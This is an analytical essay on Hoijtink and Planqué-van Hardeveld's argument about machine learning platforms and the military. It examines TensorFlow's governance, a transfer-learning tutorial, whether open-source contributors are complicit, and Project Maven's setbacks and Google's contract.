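# Marijn Hoijtink on machine learning platforms and the platformization of the military

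## What do Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld mean by the platformization of the military?

Platformization of the military, a term from international relations research, refers to the spread of machine learning platforms through the armed forces. These platforms are sets of tools, code, data and ready-made parts with which people build and run programs that learn from examples. Marijn Hoijtink and Anneroos Planqué-van Hardeveld put the term forward in *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military* (2022), an article in the journal *International Political Sociology*. They argue that understanding how AI enters military decisions requires studying the platforms on which people build it, because studying the algorithms alone misses too much. They also argue that these platforms draw outsiders into war, namely the largest technology companies ("Big Tech"), which supply the platforms,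 and the programmers around the world whose freely shared code goes into them.

Their two cases are TensorFlow, the machine learning platform Google released in 2015, and Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in April 2017 to detect objects in drone video. The department used TensorFlow for the project.

Hoijtink is a research professor at the University of Antwerp, where she leads PLATFORM WARS, a project on how digital platforms shape military practice. She took her doctorate at Amsterdam in 2016 with a dissertation on European homeland security, and has since turned to defence technology companies, the subject of *Platforms on the Frontline* (2025), which she wrote with Jasper van der Kist. Planqué-van Hardeveld came to the topic by studying Google. In her doctoral thesis, *Google's expansion into security* (2025), which she published as A. A. van Hardeveld, she asks how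 the company uses its online dominance to gain a position in security. She began by mapping thirty-two Google security products and projects from 2014 to 2018, which led her to TensorFlow. The third chapter of the thesis is a slightly changed version of the 2022 article.

### Algorithm, model and platform

Suppose an air force wants software that finds trucks in aerial photographs. Its programmers need labelled training data, which here means thousands of photographs in which people have drawn a box around every truck. The *algorithm* is the learning procedure. The program guesses where the trucks are, compares its guess with the boxes, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the next guess closer, repeating this many times. The *model* is what the programmers save when the procedure stops. It is essentially a file of numbers that, given a new photograph, can be used to mark where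 trucks probably are. The *platform* is the environment in which the programmers do this work. It provides photographs and models that other people have already labelled or trained, code for the learning procedure, and tools that shrink the finished model until it runs on a small device.

This kind of software usually relies on deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer picks out some features of the data and passes them on to the next. More layers make it harder to reconstruct exactly what the model has learned.

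The air force in this example will install the model on its computers and may never look at the algorithm again. This is one reason Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld think earlier critical research on "algorithmic warfare" focused on slightly the wrong thing.

In that research, Amoore and Raley (2017), in *Securing with algorithms*, had already described a change in how security agencies find threats. The data-mining programs of 2001 mostly searched for patterns from which agencies could derive rules for spotting future events. Machine learning algorithms find and apply new rules themselves, so agencies no longer have to start with a fixed description of a threat, and analysts can't meaningfully trace how a result was produced. Lauren Wilcox, writing in the same journal issue, studied drone strikes based on "pattern-of-life" analysis, which infers who people are from their movements and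 habits. She argued that assumptions about gender and race shape who counts as a target in the first place. Suchman (2020), in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, used Project Maven as an example of a more general confusion about accuracy. She argued that officials who praise the precision of algorithmic warfare treat hitting the intended spot and identifying a legitimate target as the same thing. A missile can land exactly where its operator aimed it even if the person there is not a legitimate target.

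Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld accept all of this but think it neglects the infrastructure behind the algorithms. In the thesis version of the article, which van Hardeveld reprints, they propose to "shift the focus of our attention away from ML [machine learning] algorithms" and toward that infrastructure. To use a learning algorithm in war, people have to collect and label data, pay for the computing, fit the model into a working system and retrain it when it fails. They do this work on the platform.

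The gap in the older work was perhaps a little narrower than this suggests. Amoore and Raley noted that other scholars had traced algorithms from advertising, finance and insurance into security, and they listed human decisions built into any algorithm, such as the choice of training data and of the threshold for raising an alarm. But they did not examine where such decisions are made for many users at once. A military programmer who takes a labelled dataset and a trained model from a platform also inherits choices that strangers made for other purposes. This seems to me the most useful point that the shift to studying platforms adds.

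### What they take from media studies

The word "platform" helps companies appear neutral. In *The politics of 'platforms'*, Gillespie (2010) sorted its older meanings into four groups: a base on which programmers build software, a raised surface on which people stand, a figurative foundation for getting ahead, and a political programme. Nearly all of them suggest something flat, open and supportive. YouTube could therefore use the same word with ordinary users, advertisers and professional media producers, and appear to all of them as a neutral host, even as it sold advertising and made choices about how to deliver videos. Google defended its part in Project Maven in a similar way. A spokesperson described the company as providing open-source tools (software whose code anyone may read, use and change) and "for non-offensive uses only".

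Unlike Gillespie, who studied the word "platform", Helmond (2015) studied the technology, using Facebook as her case in *The Platformization of the Web*. She defined platforms by their programmability, meaning that outsiders can build things on them that the owner never thought of. Outsiders do this through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules that lets one program use another's data or functions without its programmer having to know how the other program works. Platforms are also modular, so users can add, remove and swap parts.

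Helmond derived a double movement from these properties. Facebook offered other websites small pieces of its functionality, such as social plug-ins, and its features spread across the web. Data about what people did on those sites then went back to Facebook in a format that suited the company. Helmond called this double movement platformization, and Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld took the term from her.

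In 2018 Jean-Christophe Plantin and colleagues added that some platforms grow into infrastructure, becoming so large, common and durable that others rely on them much as they rely on older infrastructures. They also pointed out that whoever writes an API decides who gets which data and on what conditions.

Helmond's double movement does not fully apply to TensorFlow, because a user can download it and train models without sending any data to Google. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld acknowledge that machine learning platforms differ from social media in how they work and what they are for. In the conclusion to her thesis, van Hardeveld argues that the platform logic spreads even where no data returns to Google, because the military reorganizes itself along the same lines, gathering its data in one place and sending machine learning applications out to the battlefield. I think the concept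 still applies on this argument, but the parallel with Helmond's case is weaker, because the centre to which the data returns may belong to the military rather than to a company.

### The definition

In the military, "platform" already means a weapon system such as a ship or an aircraft, and scholars of strategy have long counted platforms to compare the power of states. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld use the word differently, although they think its familiarity matters in this field.

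In the thesis version that van Hardeveld reprints, Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld define the platformization of the military as "the rise and permeation of the ML platform", which serves "as the technical infrastructure for doing, facilitating, and experimenting with ML for decisionmaking". The abstract of *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military* describes the platform as the infrastructure for "decentralized and experimental algorithm development across the military". This emphasizes who builds the software, while the thesis definition also covers its use in decisions.

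Under either wording, the concept covers only shared environments in which many people across the armed forces can build, test, retrain and run models. It excludes a fighter jet full of software and a single finished model delivered by a contractor. Other writers have since used the phrase more loosely. For instance, Fitzgerald (2025) uses it in *Death by Data* when discussing targeted killing with metadata and location-tracking algorithms.

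### The argument step by step

The authors do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into five.

1. **Platforms steer what people build on them.** TensorFlow makes some kinds of machine learning much easier than others. Its main API is a library for deep learning, so a newcomer who follows the tutorials will probably end up with a deep learning model, including the difficulty of explaining what it has learned. Nobody forces this choice on users, and the claim needs only that convenience shapes what most of them do.

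2. **Project Maven showed the US military that it needed a platform.** The project's staff ran into unusable data, data that they could not easily share, and models that needed constant retraining. The authors root the turn toward a common infrastructure in the military's adoption of machine learning and the hopes of automation and precision that came with it, and they argue that these setbacks also led to it.

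3. **TensorFlow served as the model for what the military then built.** The main evidence is resemblance. The Defense Department's Joint Common Foundation, which it launched in early 2021, brought datasets, code libraries and other tools together much as TensorFlow does. The vocabulary matches too: Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted to "democratize access" to AI, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, used the same two words about military data. This is suggestive, but any machine learning platform needs datasets and libraries, so the likeness alone cannot establish that the military copied Google.

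4. **Building platforms ties the military to Big Tech and to open-source programmers.** The companies have the expertise and the capacity to run such systems at scale. The programmers come in through their code: when the military uses TensorFlow, it also uses the work of everyone who contributed to it, a process the authors call enrolment. Much depends here on how far the military's own platforms rest on commercial products. An army that built and maintained everything itself could have a platform without acquiring either tie.

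5. **The result spreads and speeds up algorithmic warfare.** Platforms bring machine learning closer to the centre of military organizations and also carry it out to units and battlefields. The authors' example is the "soldier coder", a soldier with training in data science who reworks algorithms at or near the front. They conclude that platforms amplify the violence that Amoore and Raley, Wilcox and Suchman had described. They offer no figures on strikes, targets or the speed of decisions, so this step leans on the earlier literature for the harm and on their own analysis for the spread.

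### How they studied it

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld say they chose TensorFlow because of its influence on the US military and because commercial platforms publish manuals, whereas military platforms are mostly secret. They read TensorFlow's guide, glossary and blog, watched recordings of its conferences, worked with its tutorials, and followed "AI for Everyone", an online course by Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research team, Google Brain. To study the military, they used policy documents, speeches, defence magazines, project descriptions, company websites and newspaper reports, nearly all about the United States. Planqué-van Hardeveld says she also checked her technical understanding in informal conversations with computer scientists and programmers. The formal interviews in her thesis belong to a different chapter, on web security certificates.

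So the authors had no access to the systems inside Project Maven. Van Hardeveld does not think such a lack of access makes research impossible, and draws on work by Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke to explain why. Someone with access to a deep learning system might still not understand its output. Secret agencies are also unlikely to be far ahead of published computer science, so a researcher can learn the general principles from public material.

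These are decent reasons to trust the account of how a machine learning platform works, but much less so for claims about what a particular customer did with one. The authors concede that the details of Google's role in Maven "remain unclear", and they turn instead to TensorFlow's "performative" role, meaning its effect as an example that officials talked about and tried to reproduce. Public speeches and policy papers are good evidence for that effect.

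Some passages are less cautious. In the version of the 2022 argument that van Hardeveld reprints, TensorFlow is "presented as a way of centralizing surveillance data", with no indication of who presented it that way. In her 2025 conclusion, van Hardeveld writes that TensorFlow "enabled the DoD to continuously centralize and label its data". The public documents behind the article do not establish that this happened inside the Department of Defense.

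## Who controls TensorFlow, and do its contributors help build military AI?

The 2022 argument depends on what TensorFlow does for its users, which is easiest to see by building something with it. TensorFlow's *Transfer learning and fine-tuning*, a tutorial for newcomers, shows how to build a model that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A program that finds trucks in aerial photographs must also mark where each truck is, but programmers usually build it around the same kind of network and in much the same sequence of steps.

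### Building an image classifier

The tutorial's code first downloads 2,000 training photographs that someone has already labelled as cats or dogs, and another 1,000 for checking the results. It then randomly flips and rotates the training photographs to train the model on more varied images than the collection contains.

Next the user loads a pretrained network, one that someone else has already trained on a different task. Here it is MobileNet V2, which Google developed and trained on ImageNet, a research collection of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, such as jackfruit and syringe. The early layers of such a network detect simple features that occur in almost any image, and the later layers detect more specialized ones. The user removes the final layer, which sorts images into ImageNet's categories, and "freezes" the rest so that training will not change it.

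The user then adds new layers through the Keras API, the part of TensorFlow in which a single line of code stands for a whole layer. Each photograph enters the network as 160 × 160 pixels with three colour values, or 76,800 numbers. The frozen network turns these into a 5 × 5 grid with 1,280 features at each position. One new layer averages each feature over the 25 positions, which leaves 1,280 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₈₀. Another computes

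*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₂₈₀*x*₁₂₈₀ + *b*)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *p* is at least one half, the program answers "dog".

Training means finding good values for the 1,280 weights *w* and the single constant *b*, which makes 1,281 numbers. A printed run of the tutorial by gunardilin (2023), in *Transfer Learning to classify images of cats & dogs*, counts 2,257,984 frozen numbers beside them. So the user trains about 0.06 per cent of the model and reuses the rest. (The tutorial's own text puts the frozen part at "8+ million", which is wrong. The network takes up 8.61 megabytes, and that is probably where the figure came from.)

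In TensorFlow's own run, the untrained model got 62 per cent of the checking photographs right, close to guessing. After ten passes through the training data, which took about 35 seconds, it got 97.5 per cent right. The tutorial then unfreezes the upper layers of the network and trains them a little too, which raises the figure to 98.5 per cent. The model made three mistakes on 192 new photographs.

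The last step is to make the model fit on a phone, a camera or a drone. One common method is to store each number in 8 bits instead of 32, usually with a small loss of accuracy. That would shrink this model from roughly nine million bytes to a little over two million. TensorFlow Lite, a set of tools within the platform, did this kind of conversion.

Downloading a trained network saves a lot of money and computing time. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld give the example of NASNet, another of Google's image networks, which took thousands of hours of processor time to train on chips that cost between one thousand and ten thousand euros each. Cats and dogs are an easy case, though, because ImageNet has many pictures of them. The tutorial recommends retraining the upper layers mainly when the new data closely resemble the old. Drone video looks quite different from ImageNet's photographs, so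 a military team would have to label much more data and do much more training than a beginner with pet pictures.

### What Google controls

Google released TensorFlow under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone download the code, change it and use it for any purpose, including commercial and military ones. Users don't have to publish their changes. Google therefore can't take TensorFlow away from anyone who has a copy, and dissatisfied programmers could develop their own version.

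Google exerts its influence through the official version of TensorFlow, which nearly everyone installs. In the thesis version of the article, van Hardeveld and Hoijtink describe how a change gets into it. An outside programmer first signs Google's contributor licence agreement and accepts that a public record of the contribution, including their name and email address, will be kept indefinitely. The programmer then submits the change as a "pull request", which a maintainer reviews. Maintainers are contributors who earned the position through earlier work and "established trust", but in projects that Google started, a Google employee is in charge of the review. A new general feature also has to pass a request-for-comment process, led by Google's developers, in which people discuss a written design.

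Large open-source projects are fairly commonly run this way, since somebody has to decide which changes go in. But it means outsiders can offer work to TensorFlow without having much say over the project's direction.

Google also rents out or lends the computers that run TensorFlow. Its Colab service lets users run TensorFlow code on Google's servers through a browser, so any data they load into it goes to the company. Google also gave selected researchers access to the TensorFlow Research Cloud, which had a thousand of its specialized chips. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld report that these researchers had to share their code in return.

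They also describe TensorFlow Extended (TFX), a set of tools that automates the whole process from raw data to working model, as "a paid service". This appears to be a mistake. Kuppala and Witcher (2026), in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, a post on Google's developer blog, list TFX among the projects for which Google accepts bug fixes from the open-source community. TFX is free software, although Google charges customers who run it on its cloud. The mistake is small, but it makes TensorFlow look more like a way to promote a Google product than it was.

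### Does anything return to the centre?

A downloaded copy of TensorFlow sends Google no data, so it lacks the half of Helmond's double movement in which data flows back to the platform. Colab does fit her pattern, but it is not a suitable place for classified drone footage.

Van Hardeveld's reply, that the platform logic spreads anyway, leaves open what Google gains. The article gives a better answer, which is that Google gains labour. Outsiders find faults and write code, and Google builds the improved TensorFlow into its own products, some of which it sells to the Defense Department. The article's example is Speech-to-Text On-Prem, a speech recognition product that runs on the customer's own premises. TensorFlow made its models possible, and Google supplied it under a contract with the department's Defense Innovation Unit. Google can therefore use the open-source community's work to profit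 from a military contract without receiving any military data.

### The claim about deep learning

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld argue that TensorFlow helped Google steer machine learning towards deep learning. They point to the choice of Keras as its main API and to its modular design, which suits neural networks. They also find that TensorFlow's teaching materials hardly discuss the limits of deep learning. One tutorial covers the problems it can cause where safety is critical, and the remedy given there is technical: the model should estimate its own uncertainty and hand over to human experts when that uncertainty is high.

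The description of the platform is accurate, but it is harder to establish whether TensorFlow changed what people would otherwise have done. Neural networks had overtaken other methods of image recognition a few years before Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Google built it to replace DistBelief, its internal deep learning system. A programmer who wanted to find trucks in video in 2017 would almost certainly have chosen a neural network on any platform. Users who later left TensorFlow mostly moved to PyTorch, another deep learning library.

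TensorFlow probably had more influence over which networks and datasets people reused than over whether they used deep learning at all. The tutorial's user starts from a network that Google designed, trained on a collection that other researchers chose, and gets an excellent result in under a minute, so there is little reason to start from anything else.

### TensorFlow in 2026

The article calls TensorFlow one of the world's most widely used machine learning platforms, which was fair at the time. In June 2022, Google's *Bringing machine learning to every developer's toolbox* (Moroney and Gordon 2022) reported that TensorFlow had three million developers and called it the most-used machine learning tool, citing a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow. Google also promised to keep developing TensorFlow alongside JAX, its newer library for research.

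Google has since largely stopped adding new features to TensorFlow. In March 2026, Kuppala and Witcher announced that work on it would "exclusively focus on" security and bug fixes, updates that keep it compatible with other software, and critical fixes from the community. They recommend Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new work on generative AI. TensorFlow Lite has moved to a separate project, LiteRT, which also accepts models from PyTorch and JAX (TensorFlow, 2025).

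Other companies had been dropping TensorFlow too. NVIDIA's *End of Life Notices* set July 2025 as the end of support for its TensorFlow packages and directed customers to JAX. In December 2025, Hugging Face removed TensorFlow from its Transformers library, which is installed more than three million times a day, and made PyTorch the library's only foundation, according to *Transformers v5* (2025). Amazon followed in February 2026 for one of its AI chips, according to AWS's *Announcing end of support for TensorFlow for Inferentia2 (Inf2)* (2026).

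By contrast, in *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (Berry, Berry and Griffin, 2026), 37.8 per cent of respondents named TensorFlow as the market leader, against 31.9 per cent for PyTorch. But the poll measured brand reputation, and the same respondents put PyTorch well ahead on innovation, by 45.0 per cent to 29.8. Many older systems surely still run on TensorFlow, which would help to explain its reputation, but decisions by Google, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and Amazon are better evidence of where new work is going.

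Researchers at Meta began PyTorch in 2016, and Meta later handed it to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, so Google doesn't own it. The PyTorch Foundation's charter puts a governing board of members in charge. According to Meta's *PyTorch Foundation*, the first board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, while technical direction stayed with the maintainers and contributors. The foundation has since grown to 33 member organizations.

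This seriously undermines the claim that Google in particular steers machine learning through its platform. If Google had that kind of control, it would be unlikely to send users to a rival's library. The broader claim about Big Tech still holds in a weaker form, since four of the six companies on PyTorch's first board were among the largest technology companies and the other two make the chips on which the software runs. Competitors sharing a board have less room to favour one company's products than Google had with TensorFlow, but a volunteer who fixes a bug still has little say in the board's decisions.

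### The enrolment argument

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld's most unusual claim, about enrolment, concerns those volunteers. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People outside Google write, test and correct parts of TensorFlow.
2. The Defense Department uses TensorFlow, either directly or inside products that it buys.
3. What the department builds in this way depends partly on the outsiders' work.
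4. People whose work goes into a technology take part in making it, whether or not they know.
5. So TensorFlow's contributors take part in making military technology.

In their conclusion, the authors go further and call the community "to some extent, complicit". This claim also depends on the premise that people who help make something share the blame for what others do with it.

The evidence for direct military use is good. Greg Allen, then head of strategy and communications at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained on a podcast why the department followed the TensorFlow and PyTorch communities. He said open-source tools are popular because they work and because users with demanding needs have tested them. He wanted the department's programmers to have the same tools they would have in industry: "we don't want you to have to use baby software". Another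 officer cited in the paper argued that open code is safer because "millions of other users" are likely to notice a fault. That is too optimistic, since serious faults have gone unnoticed in popular open-source software for years. But by this reasoning, even someone who only uses TensorFlow and reports a crash helps the military.

The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Lab*, an exercise for cadets, is the cats-and-dogs tutorial, "extracted and modified", with TensorFlow's copyright notice still at the top. The Academy's *ECE 386* (2025), a course in which cadets learn to train models and put them on small devices, also had a cats-and-dogs assignment on its schedule. The Naval Postgraduate School's *CS4326 AI on the Edge* teaches similar skills with TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch "in support of naval-mission objectives". These are classroom uses, and a cadet's pet classifier harms nobody, but the people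 who wrote and corrected the tutorial helped train air force officers in machine learning, though most of them probably don't know it.

So the argument holds as far as its conclusion about taking part, if "taking part" means only that the contributors' work was useful. It has problems when it moves from taking part to complicity.

TensorFlow is a general-purpose tool. PayPal has used it to detect fraud, Airbnb to sort photographs of flats, and GE Healthcare to improve brain scans. If everyone who improves such a tool shares the blame for its worst use, then so do the people who write compilers and statistics textbooks, and the word "complicit" no longer distinguishes anyone. David Widder and Dawn Nafus give a reason not to dismiss the question of responsibility in *Dislocated accountabilities in the AI supply chain* (2023). They interviewed people who build AI and found that dividing software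 into modules also divides the sense of responsibility. Each developer looks after one part and assumes that someone further along is responsible for the consequences. This explains how decent people can together produce something that none of them would defend, but it doesn't show that the person who sped up an image filter did wrong.

Most contributors also didn't know their work might help build military AI. Van Hardeveld herself writes in 2025 that they were enrolled "without their knowledge". That counts against calling them complicit, since we normally blame people only for what they knew or should have known. Someone who contributed in 2016 had little reason to think of drones, but after the press reported Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, a regular contributor could hardly claim the possibility had never come up.

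Each volunteer also contributes so little that, without that person's work, the military would have practically the same software. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld can answer that they are talking about the community, whose combined work does make a difference. But the community can't decide anything as a whole. It has no vote on who uses TensorFlow, and if every outside contributor stopped tomorrow, the military could keep the copy it has.

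TensorFlow's licence makes this worse because it deliberately allows the software to be used for any purpose. By the usual definition, a licence that forbids military use isn't open source. Contributors agree to these terms when they join. One could hold that against them because they accepted every use in advance, or count it in their favour because they never had the power to refuse one.

*Limits and Possibilities for 'Ethical AI' in Open Source* (2022), by Widder, Nafus and two colleagues, examines what power developers keep over the use of their software in a project that makes free tools for deepfakes, or faked videos of real people. The developers could not use the licence to stop anyone from making pornography of people who had not consented, but they could set the rules of their own forum and refuse to help with uses they found wrong. Responsibility in open source may therefore depend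 less on having written code than on controlling what surrounds it, such as the documentation, the support and the choice of features. In TensorFlow, Google's employees hold most of that control. On this view, the blame, if there is any, falls mainly on Google and the senior maintainers, and very little falls on someone who once submitted a correction.

### Llama, a harder case

Several of these excuses don't apply to Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download these language models, but only under Meta's own licence, which has a list of forbidden uses that included military use. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The same month, Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version it had trained further on material such as military doctrine, for tasks like planning operations.

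Meta banned military use of its Llama models and then lifted the ban for one side, so it can't plead ignorance, a small share in the work, or a licence that left it no choice. The ban was also weak. Days before Meta announced the change, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta replied that it had not authorized this, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

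The case is less clear for outside programmers. Few of them wrote any part of Llama, so the enrolment argument applies to them mainly through PyTorch, which Meta used to write the published code for running the models. But some had built and shared tools for Llama while its terms still forbade military use. They have a stronger complaint than TensorFlow's contributors, because Meta changed the terms after they had done the work, whereas TensorFlow's licence had allowed military use from the start.

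## What went wrong in Project Maven, and what did Google do there?

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld trace the US military's interest in machine learning platforms partly to what went wrong in Project Maven. In the thesis version of the article, they list a series of technical setbacks and then write, "It is in this context that Google was contracted". This is a causal claim, so it can be right only if the setbacks came before the contract. Some of the dates were already public in 2022. Others come from *Project Maven* (2026), a history for which the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson interviewed hundreds of people.

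### From the memo to the first deployment

The project began because the military had more drone video than anyone could watch. US drones sent back about 327,000 hours in 2011, and by 2017 US Central Command alone was collecting perhaps 700,000 hours a year. These estimates come from a 2020 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point by General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command, and the political scientist Richard Shultz. Clarke and Shultz write that a Pentagon working group began looking for ways to automate the analysis in October 2016. After two months, its members concluded that they would find a solution in Silicon Valley rather than in the military's own laboratories or among its usual contractors.

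Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who conceived the project, still had to persuade Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Work was impressed and approved the project in April 2017. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan became its director, while Cukor ran it from day to day.

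The team began with 38 classes of objects, according to a Pentagon press release quoted by 9to5Google. It met Work's end-of-year deadline for putting algorithms in the field by deploying them in Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, but with a contractor's help they later found some use for it. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. In 2018 the software reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

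### The setbacks

The article's first example of bad data is video from a Reaper drone with telemetry, such as the aircraft's position, printed on the picture. A learning algorithm processes these numbers and letters as part of the scene. If they often appear near trucks in the training images, it may treat them as a sign of a truck.

The example comes from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up only in 2018, not from Project Maven. Cook (2020) came across it there while working on wildfires and describes it in *The Humble Task of Implementation is the Key to AI Dominance*. The article on platformization says the example comes from "one project", but uses it to support a point about early experiences in Maven, so most readers will probably assume it happened there.

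Maven had similar trouble. Manson told The Wire China that the team had several years of video, but it was old footage stored in cupboards, and they couldn't get it to work with current systems. The first people to label the images were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them.

Moving the data was also slow. The military kept it in separate repositories at different levels of classification, and a system that could open one couldn't open the others. So Maven's engineers bought large hard drives, posted them to units overseas and asked for their best footage. When a drive came back to Tampa, Florida, staff copied its contents to a repository, selected the useful parts, moved them to another system for labelling, and copied the labelled data onto portable drives for the laboratory that would train the model.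 Clarke and Shultz report that fifty or more drives could be in circulation at once.

The best-known setback is one that Shanahan described to a Stanford class in 2020 (Blank, 2020, *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*). When the team first used the algorithm in Afghanistan, it realized that the training data had included no women in full-length black burkas, so the algorithm "didn't know what those were". The remedy was to collect footage there and retrain the model on it. Maven's first updates took four or five months, and later ones sometimes came about every two weeks. Shanahan thought that an AI system that went six months without an update would become useless.

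### What "50 per cent accuracy" can mean

Clarke and Shultz put the early accuracy of detections at "only around 50 percent". That is better than random guessing, because a detector has to find objects in a picture that is mostly empty.

Suppose we divide some footage into 10,000 patches, and 100 of them contain a vehicle. The model marks 120 patches. Sixty of these marks are right and sixty are false detections, and the model misses the other 40 vehicles. Three different figures could then go by the name of accuracy:

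- *Precision* is the share of the model's marks that are right: 60 out of 120, or 50 per cent.
- *Recall* is the share of the real vehicles that it finds: 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent.
- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all patches that it gets right, including the empty ones it correctly leaves alone: 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99 per cent.

A program that never marked anything would also score 99 per cent on overall accuracy, so that measure is useless here. Marking patches at random would give a precision of about 1 per cent, so 50 per cent is far better than chance, but half the marks an operator saw would still be wrong.

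Precision and recall also depend on how confident the model must be before it marks something. The same model might perform like this at three settings:

| Setting | Marks | Right | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 80% | 40% |
| Medium | 120 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| Loose | 300 | 90 | 210 | 10 | 30% | 90% |

An analyst who checks every mark might prefer the loose setting, since a false mark takes only a few seconds to dismiss and a missed vehicle may never be found again. False marks are much more dangerous when someone is using them to choose what to strike.

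The essay's 50 per cent figure is probably precision, because Clarke and Shultz mention "many false detections" in the same passage. Kraus also writes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time. Neither source gives the share of objects that the software missed. According to Manson, the team also had no baseline for human analysts, so it struggled to tell whether the algorithms did better or worse than people. Even a perfect score would only mean that the model had labelled objects correctly, and Suchman argued that whether a person is a legitimate target is a different question.

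### Google's contract and the protest

In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Maven. Google confirmed this to Fortune. In *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, Vanian (2018) reported Google's defence that the military was using free, open-source TensorFlow software on unclassified data, that the technology flagged images for people to review, and that it was "for non-offensive uses only". Google's managers told staff the contract was worth only $9 million.

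Leaked emails soon made this look incomplete. According to the emails, the contract was worth at least $15 million, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Google also saw the project as a way to win much larger cloud computing contracts. It held the contract through another firm, ECS Federal, and The Intercept saw this arrangement as an attempt at concealment. At least ten Google employees worked on the project, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Quartz reported that the emails also described a planned tool resembling Google Earth, in which users could click on a building and "see everything associated with it".

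Google's statement may have been accurate about TensorFlow, but it left out most of what the Pentagon was paying for. TensorFlow is free to download, so the contract, worth millions, had to cover more than the software.

More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". Firstpost later reported over 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She said the backlash had been bad for Google, which is fairly direct evidence that the protest worked. But Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in 2019.

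In her thesis, van Hardeveld describes how Google and the Pentagon tried to control what the public saw. Their contract required both to agree on any press release, and the Pentagon at first only hinted that it had an important commercial partner. After the news broke, Google's managers stayed vague about Maven and tried to shift attention to the company's leadership in AI, while employees kept leaking information. Members of the US government then questioned Google's loyalty because it was leaving the project, and its executives began to say publicly that they were proud to work with the military.

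A clause about press releases is common in business contracts, so it doesn't show much by itself. The leaked emails are stronger evidence, since they show executives worrying about how people would react. The Pentagon was secretive too. Kraus notes that it has exempted Maven from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

### What Manson's book adds

Given this secrecy, Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld did not determine Google's exact role. They quoted a journalist who said Google's engineers might have been walking the military through TensorFlow's manual, or the Pentagon might have been paying them to develop algorithms with drone video.

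Manson's reporting points clearly to the second. Kraus writes in his review that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A small company called Xnor.ai then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its work for Maven. The algorithms could evidently still be used after Google left, but someone had to maintain them.

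The authors could have gone further even in 2022. The Gizmodo report of June 2018 that they cite for the $250 million figure (republished by TOLOnews) already describes extensive work by Google and its partners on algorithms for the military. Manson's sources may have had reasons to present the project in a certain way, as Kraus points out, but on this point their account matches Google's emails.

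This makes Google's involvement deeper than the article could establish, which supports its argument about Big Tech. It also makes TensorFlow less important. If Google's engineers were building algorithms for the Pentagon, their labour and expertise mattered at least as much as a platform that the Pentagon could have used without them.

### Did the setbacks come first?

In July 2017 the Pentagon was still planning a competition to choose its suppliers of algorithms, so Google presumably had no contract yet. The emails leaked to Gizmodo put the award in late September 2017. The setbacks can be dated only roughly, but that is enough to compare them:

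| Setback | When | Source | Before the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry in the images | 2018 or later, in another project | Cook | No |
| Unusable old video | When the team started | The Wire China | Probably |
| Hard drives sent by post | "Early in Project Maven" | Modern War Institute | Possibly |
| About half of detections wrong | After the first deployment, in late 2017 | Modern War Institute | No |
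| No burkas in the training data | First use in Afghanistan, probably 2018 | Blank | Almost certainly not |

The order of events mostly doesn't fit. Google was already working on the software when soldiers used it and the poor detections and the burka problem appeared. Some of the failing algorithms may have been Google's, although no source identifies whose model failed to recognize the burkas.

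The problems with old video and hard drives are better candidates, because they may have begun before September 2017. But TensorFlow could not have solved the hard drive problem. It helps programmers prepare data they already have, but it doesn't give them permission to move files between classified systems. In 2020 Clarke and Shultz still called the lack of a cloud-based system for moving these files the greatest obstacle to military AI.

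The article also changes what the team learned from its early failures. It says Maven's staff had thought they only needed the best algorithms, but found they needed a centralized platform for adjusting and retraining them. It cites Cook for this, but Cook's experience was with the wildfire project. Clarke and Shultz give nearly the same account of Maven, except that in theirs the team realized it needed a new interface between the algorithms and their users, which an unnamed commercial vendor supplied.

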